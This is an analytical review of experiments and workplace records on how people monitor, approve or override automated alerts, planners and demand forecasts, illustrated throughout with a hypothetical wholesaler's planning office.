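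Problems are common in most of these experiments, but only 2% of the wholesaler's orders are faulty. This affects both the alerts and the people who search for problems. Song and Wolfe's 80% beeps had a precision of 80% because half of the clips contained a hazard. An aid with the same hit and false-alarm rates would give the wholesaler 32 hits and 392 false alarms, so only about 7.5% of its alerts would be right. Experiments in which four in five alerts are right therefore cannot show how people treat a list on which more than nine in ten are wrong.

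Song and Wolfe report that people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, especially when they are very rare, in medical imaging, baggage screening and driving. Smith and colleagues explain that people who expect few targets tend to stop searching sooner. People may also stop once they have found one target, or assume that the aid has marked all of them. A planner who corrects the quantity on a flagged order might likewise overlook that its delivery address is wrong.

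Time is the main obstacle to studying problems as rare as they are at work. At a base rate of 2%, a participant has to judge 1,000 items to see 20 real problems. This takes 83 minutes at five seconds per item, and a planner's check takes minutes. Researchers therefore make problems more common, which makes participants more alert than they would be at work. For this reason, Song and Wolfe call their own results an optimistic estimate of how drivers would behave on the road.

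### Competing work and steady reliability

Complacency means checking an automatic system less than one should, so that its failures go unnoticed. The classic experiment is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

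For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the system detected stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant detection rate were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference.

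So the participants could find the failures but had turned their attention to other work. Eye-tracking research supports this explanation. People who missed automation failures looked less at the part of the screen that would have shown them, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019). Two attempts to fix this by moving the monitoring display to the centre of the screen failed. A planning office might therefore gain little from a larger panel of unflagged orders if planners must also answer the phone.

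People watch automation more closely when it is less reliable. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people who did the task by hand.

Checking less is not always a mistake. The wholesaler's planner is right to leave unflagged orders alone, because checking one costs more on average than it saves. An experimenter who counts only missed failures would call this planner complacent. Merritt and colleagues report that some researchers prefer to compare how often a person checks with how often they should ideally check.

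### The first failure after good service

An aid's first failure is especially dangerous after a long period without errors, because people have had no reason to prepare for it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of first failure in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. The aid may give incorrect advice, which can lead to automation bias, or give no advice when it should, which reveals complacency. For the wholesaler, incorrect advice would be a recommendation to cancel an order that a hospital needs, and missing advice would be the absence of an alert about that order's late delivery.

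People can be better prepared for an aid to fail if it has often been wrong before. Song and Wolfe describe a driving experiment that compared perfect collision warnings with warnings that sounded too often. When the system then missed a critical situation, drivers who had learned to ignore the oversensitive warnings were less affected because they were already watching the road for themselves.

False alarms are still not a good safety measure. At the wholesaler, a planner who ignored all alerts would be better prepared for the 4 problems the model misses, but would miss the warnings about the 36 it catches. In Parasuraman's experiment, people noticed more failures when the system's reliability alternated, which suggests that variation could help without so many false alarms. But that experiment varied how many malfunctions the system missed, and no company would want to make its model miss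 more problems.

### Fatigue

Smith and colleagues tested how well people with training use automatic cues after a night without sleep. They analysed data from 36 active-duty military personnel with formal training in underwater threat detection. The participants searched simulated sonar scans of the sea floor in four sessions, starting at about 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. An aid circled possible targets in every session except one of the first two, when the participants were still alert. The aid imitated the hits and false alarms of systems in military use, and its accuracy stayed the same throughout.

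The cues did not help rested participants find more targets; they found 79.4% with the aid and 78.7% without it. Fatigue also did not reduce the share they found with the aid. In the two night sessions, they found 80.5% and 78.3%, and they finished sooner, in 84 and 73 minutes, compared with 103 minutes when rested.

Fatigue made people worse at judging their own answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence in false reports rose from 2.11 when rested to 2.46 in the last session, while their confidence in correct ones hardly changed. A commander who relied on these ratings would have had more trouble telling correct reports from false ones. Trust in the aid fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, but people used it much as before. They accepted about a quarter of its wrong cues and rejected about a fifth of its correct ones.

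The experiment cannot show that cues protect tired people, because nobody worked without them at night. In an earlier study by the same team, people without cues also kept up their performance through a night awake. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice are more likely to explain the steady performance. The falls in trust and self-judgement may reflect repeated use of the aid as well as lack of sleep. Each session contained only five targets of the main type, so each miss lowered a person's score by 20 percentage points.

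The result suggests that a planning office may not be able to tell that a planner is tired from the number of problems they find at the end of a long shift. If planners pass on only the alerts they feel unsure about, a tired planner may wrongly change an order without asking anyone.

### Graded alerts

An ordinary alert looks the same whether the chance of a problem is 3% or 90%. A graded alert, also called a likelihood alarm, shows how likely the problem is with a number, a colour or a word. Wiczorek and Meyer cite research in which people followed the alerts that were likely to be right and checked the less certain ones themselves. Song and Wolfe describe a driving simulator study in which graded warnings led to fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary alarms than single-stage warnings did, and drivers trusted the graded warnings more. That study tested only distracted drivers following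 a car that braked.

People can make poor use of information about likelihood. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment in which an aid with a d′ of 3 gave a verdict on each item and an estimate of its certainty. People combined this information with their own judgement so badly that their performance was close to that of the least efficient model the researchers considered. Pairs of people worked together much more efficiently.

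Labels can also mislead. At the wholesaler, a check is worth making when the chance of a problem is above 2%. An order with a 7% chance would probably be labelled "low", although checking it saves about €50 on average. A planner who skipped all "low" alerts would lose money. A label based on expected savings would avoid this.

### Telling people the error rate

Knocton and colleagues told half of their participants how often the aid would raise false alarms. These participants trusted the aid more and, unlike the uninformed ones, were about equally willing to report a mine at both settings. But they were no better at telling mines from other objects.

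Participants were told to expect false alarms in 12% or 24% of trials, but these were the percentages of images without a mine that got a false alarm. Because half of the images contained a mine, false alarms occurred in only 6% or 12% of all trials. Participants may have expected twice as many false alarms as they received, which may have affected the results.

A company could make a similar mistake. The wholesaler's model has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but 73% of its alerts are false. A planner who hears only the first figure may expect nearly every alert to be right and lose confidence in the model within a morning. The company could more clearly tell planners that about one alert in four is about a real problem, that the model misses 4 of the 40 problems, and that both numbers change with the base rate.

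### Feedback and training

In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, feedback improved results only with the better aid. With feedback, students using that aid followed its alerts more and relied more on its "pass" signals, although their trust in it did not rise. Students using the poorer aid did not learn from feedback to ignore it. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate whose advice they should not reject completely, and also feel that they should contribute something themselves. This would explain why the students used the poor aid too much and the good one too little.

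The students learned the correct answer immediately after each of 200 decisions, but planners rarely get such good feedback. A planner who reduces an order may never find out whether the original quantity would have sold. When planners do see the result, it is days later, after hundreds of other decisions. A company could give planners delayed feedback on a sample of alerts, including some they dismissed, but the experiment does not show whether this would work as well.

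Training can expose people to an aid's failures before they depend on it. All the students practised on 80 items with one of the aids and received feedback, so even those with the better aid would have seen it fail about eight times. After training, students trusted the better aid more, so they had learned to tell the aids apart. Those who trusted their aid more also relied on it more later, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.31). This short demonstration of the aid's errors was not enough for students with the better aid, who still failed to use it properly without further feedback.

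Parasuraman's result with alternating reliability is a reason to show planners the model's misses repeatedly. A company could add known faults to a practice list every few weeks and show planners which ones the model had missed. This would also give planners practice at finding faults without an alert. It is unclear how long the effect would last, since the simulator sessions took two hours in total.

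### Students, online workers and professionals

Students and other volunteers are easier to recruit than professionals. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, for example, studied complacency in a flight simulation with 120 non-pilots. Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge that real operators have far more training and experience than the students they tested, but expect the basic behaviour to be similar. Some evidence supports this expectation. Merritt and colleagues note that researchers have observed complacency in both experts and novices, and Smith's trained searchers gained no more from cues than Knocton's university volunteers did.

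The similarity may not extend to information that only a professional has. A student looking at bars on a screen sees all the available evidence, whereas an experienced planner may know that a supplier says "confirmed" when delivery is only probable, and can phone to ask. An experiment that leaves out such knowledge can underestimate what a person adds to a model.

Online questionnaires are further from the job. Merritt and colleagues paid 500 online workers $0.50 each to answer questions about their attitudes to automation and how often they would monitor an automatic system in imagined situations. They kept the answers of 475. People whose answers showed a stronger commitment to monitoring said they would monitor more often (a correlation of magnitude 0.42). The answers agree with each other, but they don't show whether someone who promises to check every order would do so when busy.

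Short sessions also cannot reproduce months of alerts. Song and Wolfe's more reliable beeps gave 20 false alarms in 200 clips, while the wholesaler's planner gets 98 in one night's list, or 24,500 over a year of 250 working days. A planner may stop opening alerts after the first few weeks or learn which types deserve attention, and an hour in a laboratory is too short to show either change.

Participants may also distrust an aid because they know they are in a psychology experiment. Song and Wolfe suggest that this could explain some of their results, and that drivers on the road might comply more because they can choose whether to use a warning system. Planners usually have no such choice once their company has installed the alerts, so a planner who finds them useless can only leave them unopened.

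## Experiments with people supervising an automated planner

In the experiments described so far, participants judged one image, clip or product at a time, and each judgement had a right answer. Planners also have to approve whole plans. Suppose the wholesaler's software proposes tomorrow's deliveries, with six lorries serving sixty shops. The plan is feasible because it keeps to the drivers' hours, the lorries' capacity and the shops' opening times. It may still be poor, for example because two lorries cross the same city to serve neighbouring shops.

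A human planner can check most rules by reading the plan, but can judge its quality only by comparing it with another plan. If the proposed routes cost €4,200 and the best alternative costs €3,900, approving them wastes €300, but the planner can't see this from the proposed plan alone. Finding the alternative is hard because a single lorry can visit ten shops in 3,628,800 different orders.

Many faults in a plan are omissions. If nobody has told the software that a bridge closes at noon, every line of the plan will look correct. A plan is also harder to repair than a single order. Moving a shop from the second lorry to the fourth may put the fourth driver over the legal hours, so another shop has to move to the fifth lorry, which arrives after that shop has closed. A human planner may reasonably accept a known fault rather than risk causing several more.

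This makes hits and misses hard to count, so researchers usually construct a case in which they know one plan is worse and record how many people choose it.

### Rerouting flights around storms

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested three versions of a program for changing an aircraft's route in flight. All three showed routes and weather on a map, with the fuel and time each route would need. In the first version, pilots drew a route by clicking on waypoints, and the computer filled in details such as fuel use and recommended altitudes. The second version added a tool that searched for the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route, meant to avoid all turbulence and rain, as soon as the case opened.

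Thirty airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying took part. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version. After training, every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

| Case and choice counted | Drawing only | Search tool | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Took the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
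| 2. Went north, the more efficient side | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3. Took the computer's eastern route, which was poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4. Went north, which was faster but riskier | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of it, but six of those who drew their own routes left more room around the storm. The researchers traced this to a waypoint where the pilots drawing routes had to choose the next leg. To do so, they zoomed in, saw that the shorter option passed close to the forecast storm, and asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots with a computed route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

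Both choices were reasonable, so this case showed a difference in thinking rather than a mistake. Layton and colleagues had not predicted this difference. They admitted that, as designers, they had overlooked the same weather uncertainty as the pilots who accepted the computer's route.

The computer helped in the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet. The storm to the south looked smaller, but that side had headwinds, while the north had tailwinds. Four pilots who drew their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in this group had not opened the wind map.

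### A poor suggestion

The third case tested what happens when the software is wrong. Storms were scattered across the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so its first suggestion went east, through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that could grow together. A western route was better, and pilots could find it with the search tool by accepting light turbulence and rain, or draw it themselves.

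Four of the ten pilots who saw the eastern route at the start chose it, though they did not accept it automatically. Nine of the ten had worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who only drew routes and three of those with the search tool. Several had found the western route but rejected it because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end of the flight. They then returned to the computer's suggestion without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One pilot said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had selected.

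Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects, which means rejecting an option because it fails on one criterion instead of weighing it as a whole. A planner at the wholesaler could reject an alternative delivery plan this way because one shop would get its bread late, and then approve the original plan, which depends on the bridge. Looking at alternatives does not help much if the planner doesn't also check the original plan for faults.

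The strategy also misled a pilot who had no computer suggestion. He chose each leg by avoiding the nearest storm, never compared the whole route with a western one, and arrived at the same poor eastern route. Another pilot who drew his own route went all the way round the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Having people plan routes themselves therefore does not guarantee a good plan.

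Layton and colleagues stress that their design led 40% of pilots to a poor plan. With only ten pilots in the group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. They report no significance test comparing the groups in this case. An exact test of four in ten against one in ten gives a p-value of about 0.3, so chance could easily explain the gap. The pilots' recorded reasoning is stronger evidence than the counts, because it shows how pilots who examined the alternatives still ended up with the poor route.

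In the fourth case, a single storm lay between Albuquerque and New Orleans. The northern route saved three minutes and 368 pounds of fuel, about 2%, but the storm was slowly moving that way. A third of the pilots chose the southern route for safety. Layton and colleagues could not say objectively which choice was right. They recommend that people always be able to build their own plan, even when the computer suggests one.

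### Before or after the person's own attempt

The three versions differed in more than the timing of the suggestion, because pilots who only drew routes never saw a computed one. Comparing the other two groups is a cleaner test of timing, since they had the same tools and differed only in whether they saw a suggestion before starting. In the table, these two groups never differ by more than two pilots out of ten. The large differences are between pilots who had computed routes and those who did not.

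Pilots did not necessarily think before asking the computer for a route. Some with the search tool glanced at the weather and asked almost at once. To test the effect of timing properly, an experiment would have to make people commit to their own plan before seeing the computer's.

The researchers also ran the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground and so have a job closer to a stock planner's. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes this version, which was otherwise identical. Smith (1997) draws on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and concludes that a recommendation early in a person's own evaluation can change how they assess the situation and the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

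An early suggestion can still be worthwhile if the software is usually right. Suppose, for illustration, that it has the effects seen among the pilots. When the suggestion is good, it cuts the share of people who choose an inefficient plan from 40% to zero. When the suggestion is bad, it raises the share who choose a harmful plan from 10% to 40%. Let r be the share of suggestions that are bad, G the cost of an inefficient plan and B the cost of a harmful one. Showing the suggestion first pays when:

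0.4(1 − r)G > 0.3rB

If a harmful plan and an inefficient one cost the same, early suggestions save money as long as fewer than 57% of them are bad. If a harmful plan costs €2,000 and an inefficient one €100, the limit falls to about 6%. The percentages come from groups of ten pilots, so a company could not use these limits unchanged. But they show why routine deliveries and a rescue plan for a hospital's supplies may need different screens.

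### Approving what the automation will do

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether requiring a person's approval before an automated system acts works as a safeguard. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Every descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction included incompatible goals. In others, the instruction was sound but the aircraft's automated systems would carry it out incorrectly.

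The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the problem lay in how the systems would carry out an instruction. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the systems and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that extra actions are hard to spot because pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the indications that would confirm what they expect, instead of scanning all the instruments. This helps them notice when an expected action has not happened, but they can miss an action they did not expect. In some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway also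 deletes the altitude limits the crew entered for the descent, and pilots often miss this because they have no reason to look.

The same can happen in an office. Suppose a planner at the wholesaler moves an order to a new supplier, and the software also resets the delivery time agreed with the customer. The planner checks that the supplier's name has changed correctly and approves the order without noticing the new delivery time.

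In a simulator study Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error on it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A company therefore can't assume that planners have checked a plan just because records show they opened it.

Requiring approval stops a bad plan only if the person notices the fault. If people notice 60% of bad plans, the other 40% go ahead under consent, just as they would under exception. Consent is safer when the person would otherwise have looked at the plan too late or not at all, but it is worse when a good plan expires because nobody has answered.

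Olson and Sarter tested only consent, so their experiment does not show whether consent or exception works better. Parasuraman's complacency experiment was closer to exception, because the simulated aircraft's system dealt with malfunctions and people had to catch those it missed. These participants also overlooked failures when they had other work to do. The tasks are too different to settle the question by comparing the two results. That would require an experiment that gave similar people the same faulty plans and varied only what happened if they did nothing.

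### How often to ask for a review

A planning system can produce a new schedule whenever an order, a delay or a breakdown changes the inputs. Each new schedule may be slightly better than the last, but someone has to read it. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), participants supervised a simulated team of unmanned vehicles while software assigned tasks and prompted them to consider new schedules at one of three rates.

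Rapid replanning raised participants' workload and led to worse results overall. People who ignored the prompts and frequently requested new plans themselves also did worse. The second finding is a correlation, because participants chose how to respond to the prompts, and those already struggling may have behaved differently.

People can easily underestimate how much time frequent reviews take. If the wholesaler's planner needs 12 minutes to understand a new set of routes, reviewing a new version every 15 minutes takes up 80% of the working day, while reviewing one every hour takes up 20%. The company could also issue a new plan only when it would save more than the planner's time is worth, except in urgent cases such as a broken-down lorry.

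*Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that schedules aircraft, vehicles and crew on the deck of an aircraft carrier. The system displays failures and the time left to deal with them, and the operator decides when to request a new schedule. This avoids constant prompts, but the operator has to recognise that the old schedule no longer works.

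### Checks, suggestions and explanations

Some faults in a plan are clear enough for software to find. RADAR is a planning assistant for fire chiefs, who build the plan themselves while the software checks it. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) describes how an early version looked for steps that a plan had to include.

The method uses landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet on the way to its goal. The software finds them by working backwards from the goal. For example, putting out a small fire requires either big or small fire engines on the scene. If neither is available, no plan can succeed, and the software raises an alert before the chief has finished planning. This deals with one kind of omission, but only for requirements that someone has entered, and it would not detect the bridge closure.

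All seven people surveyed considered the alerts relevant and felt more aware of the situation because of them. They split four to three on whether an alert should block a faulty plan or only warn about it. These are opinions about a demonstration, and nobody tested whether the seven could recognise a bad plan.

Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020) reported a larger experiment in *RADAR*. Because fire chiefs are hard to recruit, the researchers tested a sister system, iPass, on 56 university students, most of them graduates. Each participant planned a course of study for two invented students, one after the other, with 20 minutes for each. A valid plan needed 30 credits, certain courses in the right order, a specialisation, a suitable committee and a defence in the last semester.

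Each student used one of four versions. The basic version had a button that showed only whether the plan was valid. The second also had a "validate" button that identified the rule a plan had broken, such as taking artificial intelligence before computer organisation. The third had a "suggest" button that completed the plan and another button that explained the additions. The fourth had all of these tools.

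Students with all the tools finished both plans significantly faster than those with the basic version. Validation alone and suggestions alone brought no significant improvement. The full version was not significantly faster than either partial version, so the experiment does not show how much each tool contributed. Each group had only 13 to 15 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

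Planning time also fell most from the first plan to the second among students with validation, though the drop was clearly significant only for those who also had suggestions. Grover and colleagues think students learned the rules by learning the reason for each error. This may matter in a company where planners no longer build plans by hand, since a tool that only completes the plan gives them less practice.

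Students used the suggestions as a starting point. They clicked "suggest" about four times on average and then deleted and added many courses. About half of the students in the two groups with suggestions said they were happy with the final plan, a larger share than in the other groups. Students with the basic version were the least satisfied, and many of them failed to produce a valid plan.

The students' satisfaction is weak evidence that their plans were good. The software could check whether a plan was valid but not whether it suited the student, and the researchers measured time and opinions, not how well students recognised a poor plan. The written comments suggest that judging whether a plan was good was harder than checking its validity. Students with the basic version asked for help finding errors, while those with all the tools, for whom the software handled validity, asked for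 suggestions that matched their personal preferences.

Explanations had little chance to help because students rarely opened them. Students opened them an average of 0.14 times each in the group with suggestions only and 0.91 times each in the group with all the tools. iPass explained a suggested plan by listing every rule behind it, as if the student knew none of them. This list was quick to calculate but could be long.

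RADAR uses a more selective method, which lists only the differences between the software's rules and the person's understanding that are needed to explain the plan. In one example, a commander does not know that the fire chief must be told before engines and rescuers leave. The software presents the requirements for engines and rescuers separately. The commander accepts the one for rescuers, rejects the one for big engines, and gets a new plan based on the revised rules. The explanation can therefore correct either the person's understanding or the software's rules. Grover and colleagues did not test whether such explanations help people catch mistakes, and a commander could reject a rule that was right.

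### What each interface choice achieved

A screen can help people work faster without helping them notice a bad plan. The table shows these effects separately for the features that these researchers built or proposed.

| Feature | Effect on bad plans | Effect on speed, efficiency or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Person draws the plan without a suggestion | Fewest pilots chose the poor route, but the difference may be chance | Some less efficient routes |
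| Suggestion appears at the start | Four of ten pilots chose the poor route, more than in either other group, with the same doubt | All ten pilots found the efficient side in the second case |
| Check identifies the broken rule | Finds violations of known rules; no test with valid but poor plans | Significantly faster only together with suggestions |
| Explanation on request | Not measured | Rarely opened |
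| Several suggested plans | Not tested | Not tested |
| Old and new plans side by side | Not tested | Not tested |

Layton and colleagues propose showing several plans as a remedy for the failures in their third case. The computer would find the best route on each side of the storm, and the pilot would have to compare them. The researchers warn that people might then consider only the routes shown and miss a better one. The comparison also works only if the plans differ in a way that matters. For example, a human planner has no real choice among three sets of delivery routes that all use the same bridge.

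On Ryan and colleagues' carrier screen, each aircraft has a timeline that shows its current schedule above the proposed one. A second display compares the use of the catapults and the landing strip, so the operator can see whether helping one aircraft has disrupted the others. The researchers had shown the system to naval personnel but had not yet been able to run in-depth usability tests with experts.

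This layout could have exposed the kind of change Olson describes, since a deleted altitude limit would appear as a difference even to someone who did not expect it. It would not help with a fault in both versions. A planner who sees only the changes to tomorrow's routes might approve them in a minute, even though the unchanged part still includes the bridge. Highlighting the differences works best when someone has already checked the old plan and its assumptions still hold.

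What-if tests let people change a plan and see the result before they commit to it. All three flight-planning versions allowed this, and nearly all the pilots who saw the automatic suggestion in the third case explored alternatives, but four still chose the poor route. The tests calculated fuel, time and turbulence from the same forecast that produced the suggestion, so they could not show what would happen if the storms moved. A more useful test would have changed the forecast. For the wholesaler, this would mean asking what the routes would cost if the bridge closed or a lorry broke down, as well as in a different order.

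The flight-planning experiment also comes closest of these to testing what happens when people have to decide first. Drawing a route made the pilots pay attention to the storm because they had to choose a leg where the risk was highest. Having planners tick a box to confirm that they had considered the risks would not have the same effect. It might be better to have them choose between the bridge and the longer road before the software displays its routes. This would take far less time than planning sixty deliveries by hand, but a company would have to know in advance which decisions were risky.

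### Plans written by language-model agents

Language-model agents write plans in ordinary sentences and then carry them out with other software. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use such agents for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit-card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then executed it in a simulation. The researchers varied how involved people were in planning and execution.

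The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But people easily put too much trust in plans that only seemed plausible. The pilots in the flight-planning experiment had a similar problem, although their software displayed routes and numbers instead of prose.

These plans are also harder to check automatically. The "validate" button in iPass depends on a formal list of what each action requires and what it changes, and an agent's written plan may not have one. Suppose an agent at the wholesaler proposes to deal with a late delivery by checking the stock, ordering from a second supplier and telling the customer when to expect the goods. Each step is sensible, so someone who approves them one at a time may not notice that the plan does not cancel the first order, which means the wholesaler will receive everything twice.

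## Workplace records: when planners follow, change or ignore the system

Unlike a researcher running an experiment, a company doesn't know in advance which plans are poor. But planning software usually stores what it proposed and what the planner decided, so the company can later compare both with actual sales. Suppose a bakery's software forecasts sales of 100 loaves, the planner raises the forecast to 130, and the bakery sells 120. The software's forecast was off by 20 loaves and the planner's by 10, so the planner's change improved the forecast.

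Whether a change like this helps depends on its direction and size. If the forecast was too low by e, raising it by a leaves an error of |e − a|, which is smaller than e only if a is between 0 and 2e. Here e is 20 loaves, so any increase of less than 40 would have helped. An increase of more than 40, or any cut, would have made the forecast worse.

### Production planners who set proposals aside

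*An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, by Fransoo and Wiers, found that planners largely ignored the system's proposals, especially for complex problems, which are often the reason companies buy such software. The system's model represented the real situation adequately, which largely rules out one good reason for rejecting its proposals, that the software left out important parts of the factory.

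How to judge the planners depends on what "complex" means. *Marrying math and mind* (Azani, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on production planning, distinguishes complexity that comes from many items, machines and links from complexity that comes from uncertainty, such as breakdowns and late suppliers. Software handles the first kind well, but people can help with the second because they can phone a supplier or negotiate with a customer. A planner who rejects a schedule after hearing of a late delivery may therefore be right, while one who rejects it because 80 jobs are hard to follow probably isn't. Fransoo and Wiers compared planners' decisions with the system's proposals, which does not show whether the factory would have done better by following the system.

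Time pressure may also affect what planners do. *Action variety of planners* (2005), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, used planning records from a chemical plant with a simple structure, which made it easier to isolate the effect of complexity. When problems became more complex and there was no time pressure, planners used a wider variety of actions. Control theory predicts this, because more varied problems need more varied responses. A planner with a free hour might, for example, split an order, swap two machines and ask the customer to accept part of the delivery early, but might just move the date if there were only ten minutes. The plant's result covers only planners who had time.

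### Forecast changes by size and direction

The best-known records of overrides concern demand forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies. At three, planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often did harm, and lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising one.

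An earlier working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives the details. Three of the companies made medicines, food and household products. They forecast sales monthly and changed between 61% and 92% of the software's forecasts. The fourth, a retailer, forecast weekly and changed 8% of forecasts in one product group and 14% in another. The table shows the median error as a percentage of actual sales.

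| Type of change | Error before | Error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, increases | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, cuts | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, increases | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, cuts | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

When the retailer's planners raised the software's forecasts, they doubled the median error and got the direction right no more than half the time. The median forecast was neither too high nor too low before these increases, and 39% too high afterwards.

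The manufacturers' increases are harder to judge. They reduced the median error but raised the mean error from 29% to 40%, because a few were badly wrong. A company that cares most about the typical product would want to keep these changes, but one that fears being left with a lot of unsaleable stock might not.

Large changes to a forecast tend to be better than small ones. When the manufacturers raised a forecast, they got the direction right in 55% of the smaller half of the changes and 74% of the larger half. Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners make large changes when they have firm information and small ones when they are unsure. At the retailer, only 36% of the small increases went in the right direction.

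The researchers tested a ban on small changes by cancelling the smaller half of the changes in later data, and it did little good. The mean error for the manufacturers' cuts rose from 30% to 36%, because many small cuts had been in the right direction but not large enough. The mean error for the retailer's increases hardly changed, because large increases had caused most of the damage.

A statistical correction that kept the planners' changes but reweighted them, based on past results, worked better. When planners had raised the forecast, it cut the retailer's mean error from 48% to 27%, slightly below the 30% of the software's own forecast. The planners' increases may have contained some useful information, though the correction could also have fixed faults in the software's forecast. Fildes and colleagues warn that planners who know about such a correction may put in less effort, or exaggerate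 their changes to cancel it out.

Bad timing doesn't explain most of the wrong changes, though some might only have been early. If a planner expects a promotion to raise sales in March and it does so in April, an increase to the April forecast should be right. But after a change in the wrong direction, 33% of the manufacturers' next changes were wrong too, about the same as their overall rate of 32%.

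Planners may also have been reacting to poor software. At the retailer, repeating the latest sales figure gave a more accurate forecast than the software did. The companies used simple statistical methods that nobody had tuned properly, so these results could have been different with a better starting forecast.

### Changes to machine-learning forecasts

A machine-learning system produced the European grocer's 30 million forecasts, and Khosrowabadi and colleagues found a similar pattern in how planners adjusted them. Large increases, such as doubling the forecast for one product in one store on one day, were common but often inaccurate. Large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate.

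To find out what led planners to step in, the researchers trained a model to predict which forecasts planners would change, and then examined which changes had helped. Price, freshness and discounts were important. According to KLU, planners were more likely to change the forecast for a very expensive product. This is a sensible use of time, since mistakes on these products cost more, but a high price doesn't mean that the planner has information the software lacks.

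Half of all planners' changes improved the forecast, but KLU reports that the figure can rise above 70% when planners know about something missing from the system's data, such as a local event or a competitor's actions.

Planners may also treat a forecast differently because it comes from AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports on two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. In both settings, people made larger changes to poor forecasts and smaller ones as the forecasts improved. They also reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from AI than to equally poor ones from a traditional model. The researchers think people expect more from AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

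It is less clear whether the AI label matters on its own. In their journal article, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report that the label had no significant direct effect in the laboratory, but that the retailer's planners made significantly larger changes to AI forecasts. The label alone may not explain those larger changes, because the planners were also getting used to a new system that may have made different kinds of errors. The evidence for a stronger reaction to poor AI forecasts is more convincing, because that reaction also appeared in the experiments, where the researchers controlled both the label and the forecasts' performance.

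A stronger reaction is sometimes better. Suppose both systems forecast 130 loaves when demand is 100. If a planner cuts the old model's forecast by 15 and the AI's by 30, the adjusted AI forecast is more accurate. But if the AI's error was a one-off and the planner takes 30 loaves off next week's forecast too, the bakery will run out. Brau warns that such overreactions can make stock levels less stable and leave more shelves empty.

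### Knowledge and incentives

These records suggest that planners are most useful when they know about a specific event that the software hasn't accounted for. They are often less good at judging how much the event will change sales. Some methods divide the work accordingly. Walton College's *Using automation as a tool in forecasting* describes Human-Guided Learning, in which a person identifies special events and the software uses them to produce better adjustments. For example, a planner would mark the date of the town fair, and the software would estimate the fair's effect from previous ones. The method did well in the researchers' tests but was not the most accurate.

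Incentives can make a deliberate change look like a mistake. All the forecasters Fildes and colleagues interviewed said accuracy was a goal. Yet the pharmaceutical company preferred to forecast too high, and the retailer's planners often entered how much they wanted to stock instead of how much they expected to sell. If they expected to sell 100 units and wanted 30 in reserve, they entered 130. This may explain much of the retailer's large error after planners raised forecasts. The practice can still cost money, because stock software that treats 130 as expected sales may add its own reserve.

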